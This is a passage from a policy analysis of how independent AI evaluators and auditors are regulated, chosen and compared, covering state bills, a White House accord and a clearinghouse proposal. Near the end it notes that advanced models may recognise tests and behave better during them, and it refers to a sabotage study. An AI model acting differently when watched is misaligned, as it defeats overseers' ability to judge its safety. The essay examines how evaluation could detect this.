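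The table shows what the coalition's summary and press accounts of the accord mention. The statutes may add detail.

| Rule | What it does | Competence or training | Independence | Agreement between evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of advanced models to have an audit every year | None mentioned | The auditor must be an independent third party | None mentioned |
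| California SB 813 | Has a state agency convene groups to write standards for evaluators | Left to the groups | Left to the groups | Left to the groups |
| California AB 1405 | Bars anyone outside a state registry from offering or conducting an AI audit | Registration | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Virginia HB 797 | Has a state commission study and recommend licensing for evaluators | Left to a later law | Left to a later law | Left to a later law |
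| White House accord | Commits six companies to hire an external auditor | No definition of who qualifies | No definition of independence | None mentioned |

Europe has a similar gap in reporting. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 sets of rules and guidelines, including the EU's AI Act, and found that most gave little guidance on how evaluators should report their work. If a rule requires an evaluation but doesn't specify what the report must contain, it is harder to tell whether two evaluators used different standards.

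Illinois's annual audits will create a record, and the law sets requirements for publishing the results. But if a developer changes auditors and gets a better verdict, the company may have become safer, or the new auditor may be more lenient. Illinois could distinguish between these explanations by having both auditors judge the earlier year's evidence.

California and Virginia have more room to act because they have not finished writing their standards. California's groups could require every registered auditor to judge the same practice file each year, and Virginia could make this a condition of a licence. Experience with ISO/IEC 17024 suggests that either requirement would show how consistently auditors judge, which a list of qualifications cannot do.

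The Transparency Coalition hopes that AI auditors will work like the large accountancy firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a company's books. It points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. Reputation is a weaker check on evaluators who assess the risk of rare disasters. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an evaluator who calls it safe will appear to have been right 99 times in 100, and one who warns about it will usually look alarmist.

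The White House accord has a more immediate timing problem. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they finish writing the criteria, and an auditor might even help write them.

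The standards are also internal, so they may differ between companies. Six auditors could each correctly report that a different company had met its own standards, and the public would still not know whether the six companies were equally safe.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. These gaps are real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

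Schellman's commercial interest matters more in judging the remedy. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate. Requiring qualifications and accreditation would favour established firms, and evidence from other fields gives little reason to expect these requirements to make assessors' verdicts agree. Independent quality review could do more, provided the reviewer reached a verdict before seeing the first assessor's.

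### Would the proposals reveal a disagreement?

A good proposal for improving outside evaluation would show the public when two evaluators disagree about the same model. Most current proposals would make such disagreements easier to explain but would do little to uncover them.

Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators publish an audit card with each evaluation. The card would state who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. If METR and AISI had both published full cards for o1, readers could have compared the conditions under which each reached its conclusions.

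A card cannot show disagreement if only one evaluator examines the model. It would help to add a line stating whether anyone else separately judged the same evidence and, if so, on how many questions they differed. Evaluators who had no second opinion would have to say so. Staufer and colleagues' scoring already treats review this way, since a report that states it had none and justifies this can earn full marks for disclosure.

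Evaluators and auditors are also developing their own standards. METR has worked on a portable standard for testing what models can do, and Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, an American accountants' body. The offering combines a review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Repeating a test can reveal that a product has changed, but a different evaluator has to run the repeat before it can show whether evaluators interpret the results differently.

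The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes furthest, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system instead of hiring an auditor directly. This resembles the arrangement that greatly reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat, and it would stop developers from choosing an auditor they expect to give a favourable verdict.

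Neutral assignment alone would not show whether the verdict depended on which auditor the clearinghouse picked. The clearinghouse could test this by sending a second auditor to a random sample of developers and publishing both auditors' conclusions, since it would control the assignments and the money.

The results would take time to become informative. If six developers each had two auditors who answered the same 20 questions, there would be 120 pairs of answers. But with a correlation of 0.3 between answers about the same model, these would provide about as much information as 18 independent pairs. An agreement rate of 85% in the first year could mean a long-run rate anywhere from about 63% to 95%. At first, the auditors' written reasons would probably be more useful than the agreement rate.

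Developers would object to giving a second organisation access to an unreleased model, especially one with its biological safeguards removed. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk of sharing the model by having the second auditor work only from the first one's transcripts, logs and test scores. This would cost less and would test whether the two auditors interpret the same evidence in the same way. It would not reveal disagreements about which tests to run, so the clearinghouse should still repeat a few evaluations in full.

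The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, sets out eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring audits as an example, because their scope was too narrow to change much.

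Two evaluators with the same narrow scope would agree and leave those gaps, so comparing their verdicts would not answer the concern raised by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT). A broader scope could lower agreement by adding risks that are harder to judge. The CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says there is little agreement about the key risks and how they might arise. Anyone running a scheme should expect agreement to fall after widening its scope, and should not treat the drop as a failure.

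### Are frontier evaluators too different for the comparison?

Professional evaluators of advanced models could reasonably object to being compared with people who took a 3.5-day course, because the two groups do different jobs. A CertifAIEd assessor reads documents such as meeting minutes and organisation charts. SecureBio's testers examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. They ran their own benchmarks and did not have to rely on a file the client had written.

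Evaluators of advanced models also spend much of their time looking for dangers that nobody has described yet. Pressing two teams to agree too early could lead both to run only the standard tests and miss such dangers.

This objection is right about the measurements. When SecureBio reports that a model refused every request in a set, the tester's training matters little, provided the tester defined a refusal clearly. The objection is also right about the search for flaws.

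It is less convincing about the conclusions evaluators draw afterwards. The researchers in *TASTE* did not agree with one another despite their expertise. Neither did experienced reviewers of medical trials, even with a published tool that had detailed questions. Evaluators deciding whether a risk is "low" may have less to guide them.

Evaluators of advanced models can also have little time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November, 18 days after it started. OpenAI released the model four days later. By contrast, TÜV SÜD's ethics assessment of Digicust took about a year. A specialist working quickly may notice far more than a newly certified assessor, but a short deadline leaves little time to ask another team for its view.

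Advanced models are harder to evaluate than a system such as an email classifier because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. Evaluators could then all see the same good conduct and wrongly agree that the model was safe. More training in applying the criteria would not help. Evaluators would need tests that the model could not tell apart from ordinary use, or evidence from its behaviour after release.

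The evaluators' side of the argument is easy to test. AISI could remove the conclusions from its sabotage study and give the transcripts to two other teams, which would separately decide whether each refusal or suspicious action counted as sabotage. All the teams would write down their answers before comparing them. If they agreed on nearly all the difficult cases, that would be good evidence that evaluators' expertise makes their verdicts more reliable than those of briefly trained assessors.
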